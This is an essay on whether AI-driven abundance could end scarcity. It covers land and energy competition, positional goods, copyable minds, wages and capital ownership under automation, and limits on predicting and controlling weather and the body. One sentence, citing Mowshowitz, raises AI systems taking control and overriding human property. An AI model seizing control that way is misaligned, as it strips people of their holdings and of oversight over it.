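Even if robots built and ran wheat farms and solar farms for nothing, wheat would not be free, because it needs land that could hold solar panels instead. A hectare of panels in a sunny place might produce 700 megawatt-hours a year, which would earn $7,000 even at one cent per kilowatt-hour. A hectare of good wheat land yields about 8 tonnes, so an owner who got less than $875 a tonne would earn more by covering the field with panels. Wherever the two compete for land, wheat could not stay cheaper than that for long. This is three or four times its price in recent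 years. The wheat in a loaf would still cost only about 50 cents, and panels can also go in deserts, so nobody need go hungry.

### Cheaper computing and bigger bills

A steep fall in the price of something can even lead people to spend more on it. Suppose a hospital pays an AI $1 to read a scan and buys 1,000 readings a month. Computing then becomes a thousand times cheaper, so the same readings cost $1 in total. The hospital finds new uses for the AI, such as rereading every old scan and simulating several treatments for each patient. Soon it buys enough computing each month for 4 million readings, and its bill is $4,000 instead of $1,000.

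When a good gets cheaper, total spending on it depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If each 1 percent fall in price raises purchases by about 1.2 percent, a thousandfold fall in price multiplies purchases by 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000, and spending by about four. If each 1 percent fall raises purchases by only 0.8 percent, purchases rise about 250-fold and spending falls by three quarters.

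In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use water in a desert as an example of a good for which demand grows too little to make up for a falling price. The owners of a few oases can charge a great deal, but if they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, the price falls so far that they earn less in total. Trammell and Patel expect total earnings from robots and computers that can do every job to rise as more are built, because people will keep finding valuable work for them. Computing has followed this pattern so far, since computers use far more electricity now than in 1950 despite enormous gains in efficiency.

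The hospital in the example is much better off, but it still has to choose between simulations, and each one uses chips and power that another buyer wanted.

### Keynes's two kinds of need

Musk expects money to lose its purpose once machines make more than anyone could consume, which requires human wants to have a limit. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that some of them do. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he distinguished absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs would make them superior to others. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living, but thought people would soon have enough to meet their absolute needs and would then prefer to put their energy into other things.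 Without major wars or a large increase in population, he wrote, humanity might solve its economic problem within a hundred years.

Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold by 2030. The prediction has held up well for the United States. *Imagine There's No Scarcity* (Roberts, 2025) puts real output per head there at about $9,000 in 1930 and $70,000 now. Americans have not lost interest in money, however. Hanson's *Keynes' Forager Future* (Overcoming Bias, 2012) argued that Keynes seemed to assume people would act together to suppress their desire for status. Keynes did not consider that individuals might keep working full time to get ahead of one another, or that nations might encourage them to.

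This record is stronger evidence against Keynes's forecast of contentment than against his distinction between absolute and relative needs. Americans spent roughly a quarter of their disposable income on food in 1930 and spend about a tenth now, which is what we would expect if the need for food has a limit. But some absolute needs have no limit. Someone might want to live another thousand years regardless of how long other people live, and would then need a thousand years' supply of other goods.

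People can also want a scarce thing for its own sake. A beach that comfortably holds 1,000 visitors a day would need about 22,000 years to give everyone now alive a single visit. Wanting to swim there is an absolute need in Keynes's sense, but machines cannot meet it for everyone.

### Goods that machines cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about such goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and coined the term "positional good". The term now usually means a good whose value depends on others having less of it, such as first place in a race. Hirsch used it more broadly. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) interprets him as meaning any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term, unless people accept lower quality.

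Supply can be fixed for several reasons. Nobody can make another old-master painting, because the painters are dead. A status symbol stops conferring status when everyone has one. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), The Harvard Crimson's review of Hirsch's book, gives the example of a Paris dress. Crowds spoil some goods even for people who don't care about status. An undiscovered village no longer offers what tourists came for once enough of them have found it, even though its houses are still pretty.

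As people get richer, they compete harder for these goods. Those with open access become crowded, those with owners rise in price until only the richest can buy them, and jobs require ever longer qualifications. If ten people want three senior posts and each studies for an extra year to get ahead, they spend ten years of effort and there are still only three posts, even if every applicant has a superintelligent tutor. The Harvard Crimson compares this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone else does too.

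Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch counted too many goods as positional. Harvard has a limited number of places, but nothing limits the number of degrees in general, and a growing economy creates more good jobs. People can also opt out of most contests, since someone who cannot afford Manhattan can live happily in Minneapolis. Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, even sees the competition for desirable locations as a force that spreads the benefits of growth.

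Lee makes a good case that fixed supplies don't necessarily prevent weak post-scarcity. The argument doesn't extend to strong post-scarcity, because a person who settles for Minneapolis has given up something they wanted.

Abundance might also lead people to create scarcity on purpose. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* describes an experiment by the economists Alex Imas and Kristof Madarasz, in which people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good when they learned that a randomly chosen group could not buy it. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, this premium shrank sharply if AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that anyone could make more of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a "status games economy" in which, as machine work becomes almost free, people would pay extra for cryptographic proof that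 an object is authentic or that a human helped make it.

### Which substitutes would work?

Whether a copy can satisfy a want depends on what exactly the person wants.

| What people want | Kind of need | Could machines supply everyone? | Would a virtual copy do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, shelter, ordinary medicine | Absolute | Yes, while energy and materials last | No, a living body needs the real thing |
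| First place or the highest rank | Relative | No | Partly, through separate contests |
| A particular beach or street | Mostly absolute | No | Yes for the view, no for being there |
| An original painting | Either | No | Yes for the image, no for its history |
| Time with a particular person | Mostly absolute | No | Yes for conversation, no for the relationship |
| Power over other people | Mostly relative | No | Only for the feeling of power |

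Molecular manufacturing might one day copy a Rembrandt so exactly that no expert could tell the two apart. The copy would satisfy anyone who wanted to look at the painting, but not a collector who wanted the canvas that Rembrandt touched, because even a copy with perfectly matching atoms would have a different past.

Virtual worlds could create many more contests, so far more people could be champions of something. Eight billion people could each hold a world title if each played a different game, but a title means little when nobody else competes for it. Anyone who cares about being the best at the most popular game would still have billions of rivals.

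Automation would make human company more plentiful overall, because people who no longer had to work would have more time for their friends and children. The attention of a particular person would still be scarce. A singer with 100 million fans would need about 285 years to give each of them one minute, working sixteen hours a day. An AI double could talk to them all at once, which might please fans who wanted a conversation but not those who wanted the singer to know who they were.

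In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. Workers would move into it from jobs that machines had taken over, much as American farm workers once moved into factories and offices. In an interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel asked whether people serving other people could ever make up a big part of an economy in which machines can physically do anything humans can.

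Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the world's best, has perfect information about its patient, never tires and is available at any hour, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist. Many patients probably would not, because they want to get better. His argument is weaker for weddings, friendships and live theatre, which people value largely because other people are there.

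No technology can make power over other people abundant, because two people cannot both have the final say over the same decision. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel lists control over others and positional goods as exceptions to the idea that a technological utopia could give people virtually anything. Simulated subjects might satisfy a would-be emperor, but if the simulation were so detailed that they had minds of their own, they would be more people whose wishes conflicted with the emperor's.

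Changing people's desires would end conflict over more kinds of goods than copying would, but it would do so by removing the want, not by supplying the good. Someone who stopped caring about rank would no longer need first place, and someone who came to prefer the virtual beach would leave more room on the real one. People would still need food, however, and changing one person's desires can hurt others. For example, a friend may still want the company of someone who has removed their own wish to give it.

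### Minds that can copy themselves

Keynes's forecast assumed "no important increase in population", and he named the power to control population as one of four things that would decide how soon abundance arrived. Population growth has been less of a problem than many people feared, since birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer. It could become a much bigger problem if minds ran on computers.

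Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that people learned to copy human brains into computers before anyone built human-level AI. Because these "uploads" could reproduce quickly and cheaply, he expected wages to fall even though total wealth would rise. In a later passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, Hanson put the world's median income at about five times subsistence, the least a person can live on. He thought incomes must eventually fall, either because people learn to make new people much faster or because economic growth drops below the rate at which population can grow.

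The clergyman Thomas Malthus had made a similar argument in 1798. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that the argument has been a "colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but he thought it would finally apply to minds that people could copy like software. If a law firm can make another copy of its best lawyer for the price of a computer and some electricity, no copy can charge much more than that. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore expects wages to fall close to the full cost of the hardware that runs these minds.

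Even a very rich society could quickly use up its surplus if minds could copy themselves. Suppose everyone has a thousand times what they need to survive, output doubles every year, and the number of minds doubles every month. The average mind would be down to subsistence in eleven months. Only a few minds would have to take part. If one in a million copied itself at this rate and the others never did, its descendants would outnumber everyone else in 20 months. Copying would slow when computers and power ran short, but the minds would already be poor by then.

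Schwitzgebel suggests that today's low birth rates could be a temporary lull in a longer cycle. Settling space would not remove the limit, because the speed of light restricts how fast new territory can open up. He expects crowding to be most obvious for those who stay near the starting point.

Even if wages fell, people who owned land or shares and made no copies could live on the income from their property. Hanson thought everyone could gain because total wealth would grow. Copies that owned nothing would be poor, but existing people would become poor only if they lived on wages or had to share what they owned.

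A society could also limit copying, as Bostrom proposes in arguing for population control across national borders. He warns, in a line Smith quotes, that some of the necessary steps may have to come before technology "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them".

Enforcement would not need to be perfect, because a secret copy needs hardware and power, and an illegal lineage would become harder to hide as it grew. But authorities would have to catch it early, since one mind becomes about a thousand after ten doublings and about a billion after thirty. Distance would make this much harder. If a violation happened 50 light years away, authorities on Earth would learn of it 50 years later, and any response would take at least another 50 years to arrive.

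Limits on copying would also have serious drawbacks. Inspectors would need to know what was running on every computer powerful enough to hold a mind, which could mean inspecting the thoughts of people who lived on those computers. Some authority would have to decide who could have descendants, and it would need enough power to enforce its decisions for as long as the society lasted. If it abused that power, people might have no way to remove it.

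Coordination could therefore keep everyone rich, at least where one authority could respond in time. But people would have to give up some of their privacy and their freedom to reproduce, so this would fall short of strong post-scarcity, which requires both as well as wealth.

### How wages could fall while output soars

Even if nobody copied a mind, many people might receive little of what machines produced, because wages could not exceed the cost of having a machine do the same job. If a robot can clean a hotel room for 50 cents, a human cleaner can earn at most 50 cents for cleaning it, however rich the guests are.

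Automation can raise wages before it reaches that point. Better machines let a worker produce more in an hour, and the jobs that machines cannot yet do become more valuable. Hanson models both effects in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* and finds that wages rise at first as computers become more productive, but can fall once computers do most jobs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that automation always raises output per worker, but that wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour.

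Wages can rise even when workers' share of income falls. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labour's share of US income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and further automation would still raise average wages. If output rose tenfold while labour's share fell from 58 to 10 percent, total wages would rise by about 70 percent, but with the same growth in output they would drop by more than 80 percent if the share fell to 1 percent.

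Restrepo argues that workers as a group would not earn less than before. They could set up a zone without advanced AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least as much as they could earn there. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the owners of machines also want. In the wheat example, farmers in the zone would have to outbid the solar panels' owners for their fields.

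Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he says, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is reassuring only for workers who own some of these resources, because the total could rise while wages fall.

### Who would own the machines?

If machines generate nearly all income, most people can prosper only by owning some of them or receiving part of that income. Trammell and Patel describe current inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poorer families with some wealth often hold it as a house, which can't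 be used to produce robots.

Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich usually save more and earn higher returns. If one family's fortune grew by 20 percent a year and another's by 15 percent, the ratio of the first to the second would increase more than eightfold in 50 years.

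In the past, a shortage of workers to run the machines held this process back, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Machines that could replace workers would remove this limit. They would also take away the main advantage poor countries have had in catching up with rich ones, plentiful labour that new equipment can make more productive.

Great inequality is compatible with weak post-scarcity. If the poorer half of a society now receives 10 percent of total income and output rises 100-fold, that half will be better off as long as its share stays above 0.1 percent. This holds for goods that machines can multiply, but relative wealth matters more for goods they can't, such as beaches, because those go to the highest bidder. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires competing for the world's most beautiful beach while ignoring the houses around Kansas City.

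Models of future ownership depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the foreign owner of an AI system ends up buying a country's whole capital stock, largely because the model includes nothing else for that owner to spend the profits on. Adding foreign trade to the model replaces this single result with a range. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel assume humans will still hold most capital and that others will respect their property indefinitely. If AI systems took control, or a government seized the machines, today's shareholdings would matter much less.

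This is why Khosla qualified Musk's forecast in July 2026. He replied that money would stop mattering by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg explains that Khosla sees creating abundance through technology and finding the political will to share it as two separate problems. Khosla adds a condition missing from Musk's argument about robots, but he does not show that good politics could make money irrelevant, since people would still need some way to decide who got the beach.

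Redistribution might be easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. The tax would slow growth by discouraging saving, and it would require agreement between countries because investors can move their money. If investors send all new investment to a low-tax country, that country will hold twice as much capital as its rival after around a decade at a 5 percent annual return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return.

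Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat the taxation of autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem. A heavy tax on growing AI systems leaves less to tax in future, just as cutting too many trees now leaves less wood for later. The best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. They also assess taxes on robots and computing, and public investment funds that could own shares on citizens' behalf. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

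Land is easier to tax than machines because nobody can move it abroad. But natural resources now earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, so a tax on them alone could do little to reduce inequality. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 percent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, at which point owning land and sunlight would matter more than owning machines.

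Sharing the returns equally would make the population problem harder. If a public fund paid every mind the same amount, someone who made 999 copies of themselves would turn one payment into a thousand, at everyone else's expense. Trammell and Patel note that if governments capped inequality, the future could belong to whoever had the most descendants. A government could require people to support their copies out of their own share, but it would then have to track every copy.

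## How completely could the environment be controlled?

Taken literally, complete control of the environment would mean producing any physical state, anywhere, on demand. It is unclear whether machines could give people even the weather they wanted, and two neighbours with equal shares in every machine on Earth could still want different weather. Judging the claim requires separating prediction from control, since each is possible without the other. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse decades ahead to within seconds but cannot stop it, while a thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without forecasting the weather outside.

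### How far ahead can anyone predict?

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially even though the system follows exact laws. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half. An initial error e then grows after t days to

e × 2^(t/1.5)

and the forecast becomes useless once this passes some tolerable size. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times better allows about ten more doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, and so buys about fifteen more days. The next fifteen days require another factor of a thousand. A whole extra year would require measurements about 10^73 times better, which makes no sense for air made of separate molecules.

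Better measurement might help even less than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster in small eddies and then spread to larger ones. Suppose an error as wide as a storm system ruins a forecast in seven days, halving the error's width adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75 days, and so on. The forecast then fails in less than 14 days, however small the first error was. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and many have accepted a limit of about two weeks for detailed forecasts.

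Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They made two forecasts for every day of 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and worked backwards through the model to find small changes in the starting state that would have reduced the error. These changes, about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, cut the average squared error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 cases where they adjusted the starting state over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and kept some skill until day 33.

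Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. The changes to the starting states also made up for some of GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its squared error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. They still think the most natural explanation is that large weather patterns are predictable for at least a month and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly.

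Small errors may stay small in an AI weather model even when they would grow in the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the models' lack of a butterfly effect to training data that leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. In a test on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a model trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables forecast them about seven times more accurately than a model trained on the full data. But only the second model reproduced the rapid growth of errors in the true equations. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, while the hourly version lasted 2 days but behaved more as if it had a butterfly effect.

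The missing detail also lets AI models run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, so tiny errors grow very rapidly when the true equations are run in reverse. Yet one of Hassanzadeh and colleagues' models could reconstruct past weather for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forecasts. This doesn't breach the second law of thermodynamics, because the model had learned a simplified atmosphere that is less irreversible than the real one.

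The ultimate limit on weather forecasts is still in dispute, and some earlier estimates were far too pessimistic. According to one, forecasting from past data alone would require 10^30 years of records. That figure was based on finding a past day that closely resembled today, whereas current AI models learn general patterns from about 40 years of data.

Practical gains so far are more modest. The hurricane model's three-day forecasts match earlier models' two-day ones, which is roughly a decade of ordinary progress according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model now produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm, to catch rare but dangerous ones. In September, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that it was predicting storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official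 forecasts. If errors double every day and a half, an extra day of forecasting is equivalent to cutting the initial error by 37 percent. That can save many lives in an evacuation, but it is a very small step towards forecasting a particular storm a year ahead.

### How chaos can help a controller

Chaos magnifies deliberate pushes as well as errors. If differences double every day and a half, a push made fifteen days early has about a thousand times as much effect as the same push made at the last moment. Early pushes matter because large storms are too powerful to overcome by brute force. A typical hurricane releases heat about 30 times as fast as humanity uses energy.

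Choosing the right push is difficult because the sensitivity that magnifies its effect also makes that effect hard to predict. A controller can deal with this by making many small corrections, each based on a short-term forecast. A cyclist stays upright this way without knowing which way the bicycle will lean a minute later.

The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a general method in 1990. A chaotic system often passes close to states where it would stay if undisturbed. The controller waits until the system comes near one of these states, then nudges it at every step to keep it there.

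Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, tried the method on a simple chaotic formula:

x(next) = r × x × (1 − x)

When r is 3.7825, most starting values of x jump around chaotically, but a value of 0.7356 stays where it is. Suppose x is 0.7406, which is 0.005 too high. If the controller does nothing, the next value is 0.7267, which is 0.009 too low, and the error keeps growing. With Touchette and Lloyd's settings, the controller raises r by seven times the error, to 3.8175, a change of less than 1 percent. The next value is then 0.7334, which is 0.002 too low, less than half the original error.

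In their simulation, a controller switched on at step 50 held x near the target for a hundred steps, and chaos returned as soon as the controller was switched off. To hold x within a given band, the controller had to measure x to within about two thirds of the band's width.

### Steering simulated weather

People have tried to modify hurricanes since 1947, when an aircraft dropped dry ice into one over the Atlantic. In 1961 an aircraft released silver iodide into Hurricane Esther to change how its clouds formed. A US programme continued the attempts for about two decades without confirming any reliable effect. Cloud seeding in general has had limited success, mainly because it works only where the air is already saturated with moisture.

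Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, proposed using chaos instead. They worked with three equations that Lorenz published in 1963, whose solution circles one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times. One simulation represented nature, and the controller received only imperfect measurements of it. The controller ran several forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any of them switched wings, it gave the simulated nature a tiny push based on the difference between the best and worst forecasts. *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) reports that this kept the system on the chosen wing at least 80 percent of the time. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, then used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger toy model, even though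 the controller could observe only part of it.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to a much more realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, a controller made 100 one-hour forecasts and used them to choose where to remove moisture from the lowest layer of air. The best places were about 250 kilometres from the centre of the storm. Drier air there weakened the tall clouds around the eye, which reduced the heat that drove the wind. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all except the one that limited the controller to the fewest places.

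The controller could act on areas smaller than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas an earlier plan to cool the sea would have required about 100,000. But it had to measure wind, temperature and humidity at about a million points every hour, far more closely than anyone measures a real storm. It also had to remove about half a gram of water from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, or almost 300,000 tonnes over 1,000 square kilometres, and the target area kept moving. Sawada and colleagues suggest that a chemical film on the sea might reduce evaporation enough, but how well it would work on a real ocean and what side effects it would have are unknown.

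They do not claim that the plan is practical, and a single idealised storm is little evidence of how often it would succeed. Still, the obstacles they identify are cost and engineering problems that a superintelligence with a large automated industry might overcome. Weakening dangerous storms is therefore a reasonable hope under the weaker claim about surroundings. Choosing the weather everywhere, down to each gust, would be a much larger task.

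### How much control information can buy

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that applies to controllers of every kind. Feedback can remove no more disorder from a system than the best blind control could remove, plus the information that the controller gathers:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller. ΔH(closed) is the fall in the system's entropy, in bits, when the controller observes the system before acting. ΔH(open) is the largest fall any single action could achieve without observation, across all possible initial probabilities of the system's states. I(X;C) is the mutual information, the number of bits the controller's reading provides about the system.

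A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy. Suppose a controller has to turn it off, but can only press a button that switches it between the two states. If the controller cannot see the lamp, pressing the button removes no entropy, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information, presses the button only if the lamp is on, and so always leaves the lamp off. This removes one bit of entropy, which is the maximum.

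If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies only 0.53 bits of information. The lamp is then left on one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has again removed exactly as much entropy as the sensor supplied in information.

In their later paper, Touchette and Lloyd prove the limit by treating a controller that has taken a reading as a blind controller acting on a less uncertain system. The reading reduces the uncertainty by I(X;C) on average, and the controller's action can then reduce it by at most ΔH(open) more.

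Blind control can be very effective when the available actions force many states into one. A button that always turned the lamp off would remove the whole bit of uncertainty about its state without a sensor, though the Landauer bound requires the surroundings to absorb some heat. A roof is also blind control, since it keeps a room dry whether or not it rains. People already control most of the conditions that matter to them this way, with walls, dykes and insulation. A superintelligence could protect a city from hurricanes without steering them, by rebuilding the city to withstand them.

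Controlling a chaotic system without measuring it can leave it more disordered than before, because the disorder grows whatever the controller does. In the formula that Touchette and Lloyd tested, disorder grows by about 0.59 bits per step, so the controller must learn at least that much at every step to keep it from increasing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends this kind of analysis to chaotic systems with many variables. If the atmosphere had a million independent patterns of disturbance, each doubling every day and a half, the controller would need at least 670,000 bits or so a day, less than a typical phone photograph contains. The hard part of controlling large-scale weather is therefore collecting the right bits and acting on them in time, since the minimum number of bits is no great obstacle.

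Earth's atmosphere contains about 10^44 molecules, which collide roughly 10^53 times a second. Each collision magnifies small uncertainties, so directing every molecule would require at least one new bit of information per collision. A controller with finite memory would also have to erase those bits. The Sun's entire output could power only about 10^47 erasures a second at room temperature, a millionth of the number needed. Freezing the air solid would hold the molecules roughly in place without any observation, but would make it unbreathable. The literal claim about surroundings therefore fails even for one planet's air, at least if "any state" includes the position of every molecule.

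### When the best action is hard to find

A controller may have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out the best action. Suppose a river basin has 300 dam gates, each open or closed. The gates can be set in about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could try them all. The controller needs a faster method, and some problems may not have one.

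Computer scientists count a problem as easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of such problems. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve everything in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. But the question was still open in early December 2026, as Quanta Magazine noted in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*.

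Some problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard. For example, suppose an engineer wants to divide radio stations between two frequencies to separate as many interfering pairs as possible. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number. A fast method that guaranteed 88 percent for every network would also solve every problem in NP, so if P and NP differ, no superintelligence could find one.

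Another result from the same autumn shows that intelligence can overturn a supposed limit and then run into a real one. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it in sound recording, weather models and much else. The standard fast method, from 1965, takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that on 24 November OpenAI proved that computers that only add numbers and multiply them by constants can do this in about n times the square root of log n steps, but no fewer.

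For a million measurements, the obvious method takes about a trillion steps, and the 1965 method takes about 20 million. The new minimum is about 4.5 million, ignoring constant factors that could cancel the gain in practice. The 1965 method was about 50,000 times faster than the obvious one, but the latest improvement is less than fivefold. No further significant gain is possible within this model of computing.

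These limits are less restrictive in practice, because hardness results concern methods that must work for every possible case, and real cases often have structure that makes them easier to solve. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Delivery companies can usually accept a route that is 1 percent too long. A controller can also change the problem, for instance by building a larger reservoir so that the exact setting of each gate matters less.

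In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) recalls his earlier argument that, if P and NP differ, better answers to some problems will come only from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. That goes too far, since cleverer methods made the record route possible. He later makes the stronger point that a machine can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

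Some problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurzweil accepted a related limit in his 2002 talk, saying that the outcome of some processes cannot be predicted without simulating them, and that simulating the whole universe would presumably mean stepping outside it. A controller inside the world would have to rely on simplified models, which are often good enough for a river or a storm but less likely to be for another mind that is trying to be unpredictable.

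### Controllers who want different things

Suppose a farmer wants rain over a valley on Saturday and a hotel owner there wants sunshine. Neither new physics nor greater intelligence can give them both full control of the weather.

Chaos could make such a conflict harder to manage. If the farmer secretly gives the atmosphere a small push fifteen days ahead, its effect will be about a thousand times larger by Saturday. A hotel owner who notices after three days can cancel it with a push four times as large as the first. After twelve days, the cancelling push would need to be about 256 times as large as the first. Each side would want to watch the other as closely as the weather, because a hidden push could spoil a plan that took a great deal of computing to prepare.

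Superior intelligence does not guarantee victory either. If an attacker tosses a fair coin to decide which of two harbours to strike, a defender that can protect only one will guess correctly half the time on average, however intelligent it is. The defender could do better by building a second set of defences, but that would require more resources rather than more intelligence.

One party could escape the conflict by defeating all the others. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel acknowledges that a despot could control everyone else. Only the despot would then have complete mastery, and others would have whatever control the despot permitted. Even the despot might have to keep guarding against new rivals, including minds that copied themselves.

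Agreement is the more attractive alternative, and Schwitzgebel thinks superintelligences might cooperate on vast and beautiful projects. Governments have already made one agreement about the weather. After the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to wash out enemy supply routes, countries drew up a convention, opened for signature in 1977, against the hostile use of such techniques. The farmer and the hotel owner could agree on rain at night and sunshine by day. Both might be satisfied, but each would have given up the power to change the weather alone.

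## How completely could people remake themselves?

The farmer and the hotel owner could also settle their quarrel if one of them learned to love rain. Changing oneself looks easier than changing the weather, because a person's body and mind are small, within reach and claimed by nobody else. Bostrom calls complete power to change oneself "autopotency" and places it on the last step of his ladder of utopias.

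Autopotency combines three powers that people could gain separately. Power over the body would let someone keep the health of a thirty-year-old for centuries. Power over moods and abilities would let them end a depression in an afternoon or wake up speaking Finnish. Power over values would let them stop wanting fame, or start caring about strangers as much as about their own children. The main obstacles to controlling the body are biological, whereas someone who could rewrite their values would have to decide which values to have.

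### Does the second law make ageing inevitable?

Ageing looks like an example of the second law of thermodynamics. Proteins clump together, cells lose their specialised roles and wounds heal more slowly. *The entropic view of aging* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides life into three stages. A growing body builds order, a young adult's body maintains it, and an ageing body loses order faster than it can restore it. The paper attributes the last stage partly to evolution, because maintenance takes energy and natural selection only weakly favours keeping an animal in good condition after it has reproduced.

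*How can aging be reversed?* points out that a living body is not an isolated system. The second law of thermodynamics therefore does not forbid repair while the body has food. An adult takes in about 8 million joules of free energy a day and gives off nearly all of it as heat.

The minimum energy needed for repair is tiny. Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA to help control which genes are active. The human genome has about 28 million main sites for these tags, and a body has roughly five trillion cells with a nucleus. If ageing had scrambled every site in all those cells, the Landauer bound for resetting them at body temperature would be about 0.4 joules. The body uses that much energy in less than a hundredth of a second.

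An old body contains hardly more entropy than a young one. A 70-kilogram person, who is mostly water, has an entropy of at least 200,000 joules per kelvin, and scrambling all those tags would add about a thousandth of a joule per kelvin. The added disorder matters because of where it is, so researchers on ageing usually measure the uncertainty in particular biological data. If 90 percent of cells have a tag at a certain site, the entropy there is 0.47 bits per cell, and it rises to 1 bit if only half do. Wu and colleagues cite a Chinese study that found higher entropy of this kind in people over 70 than in people aged 45 to 70. People over 90 had less of it than the other elderly people, which suggests that those who live longest lose order more slowly.

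Living matter can last a very long time if it has a supply of free energy. Everyone alive descends from an unbroken line of cells more than three billion years old. That line has lasted partly because dividing cells share out their damage, as the biologist Vadim Gladyshev points out in *Foundations of Gerophysics*. If a cell contains 1,000 clumps of damaged protein and makes no more, each of its descendants will contain about one after ten divisions. The line has also lasted because badly damaged cells die and leave no descendants. Neither process can preserve a whole person, because most neurons never divide and nobody can discard a brain and keep its memories.

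### Is the lost information really lost?

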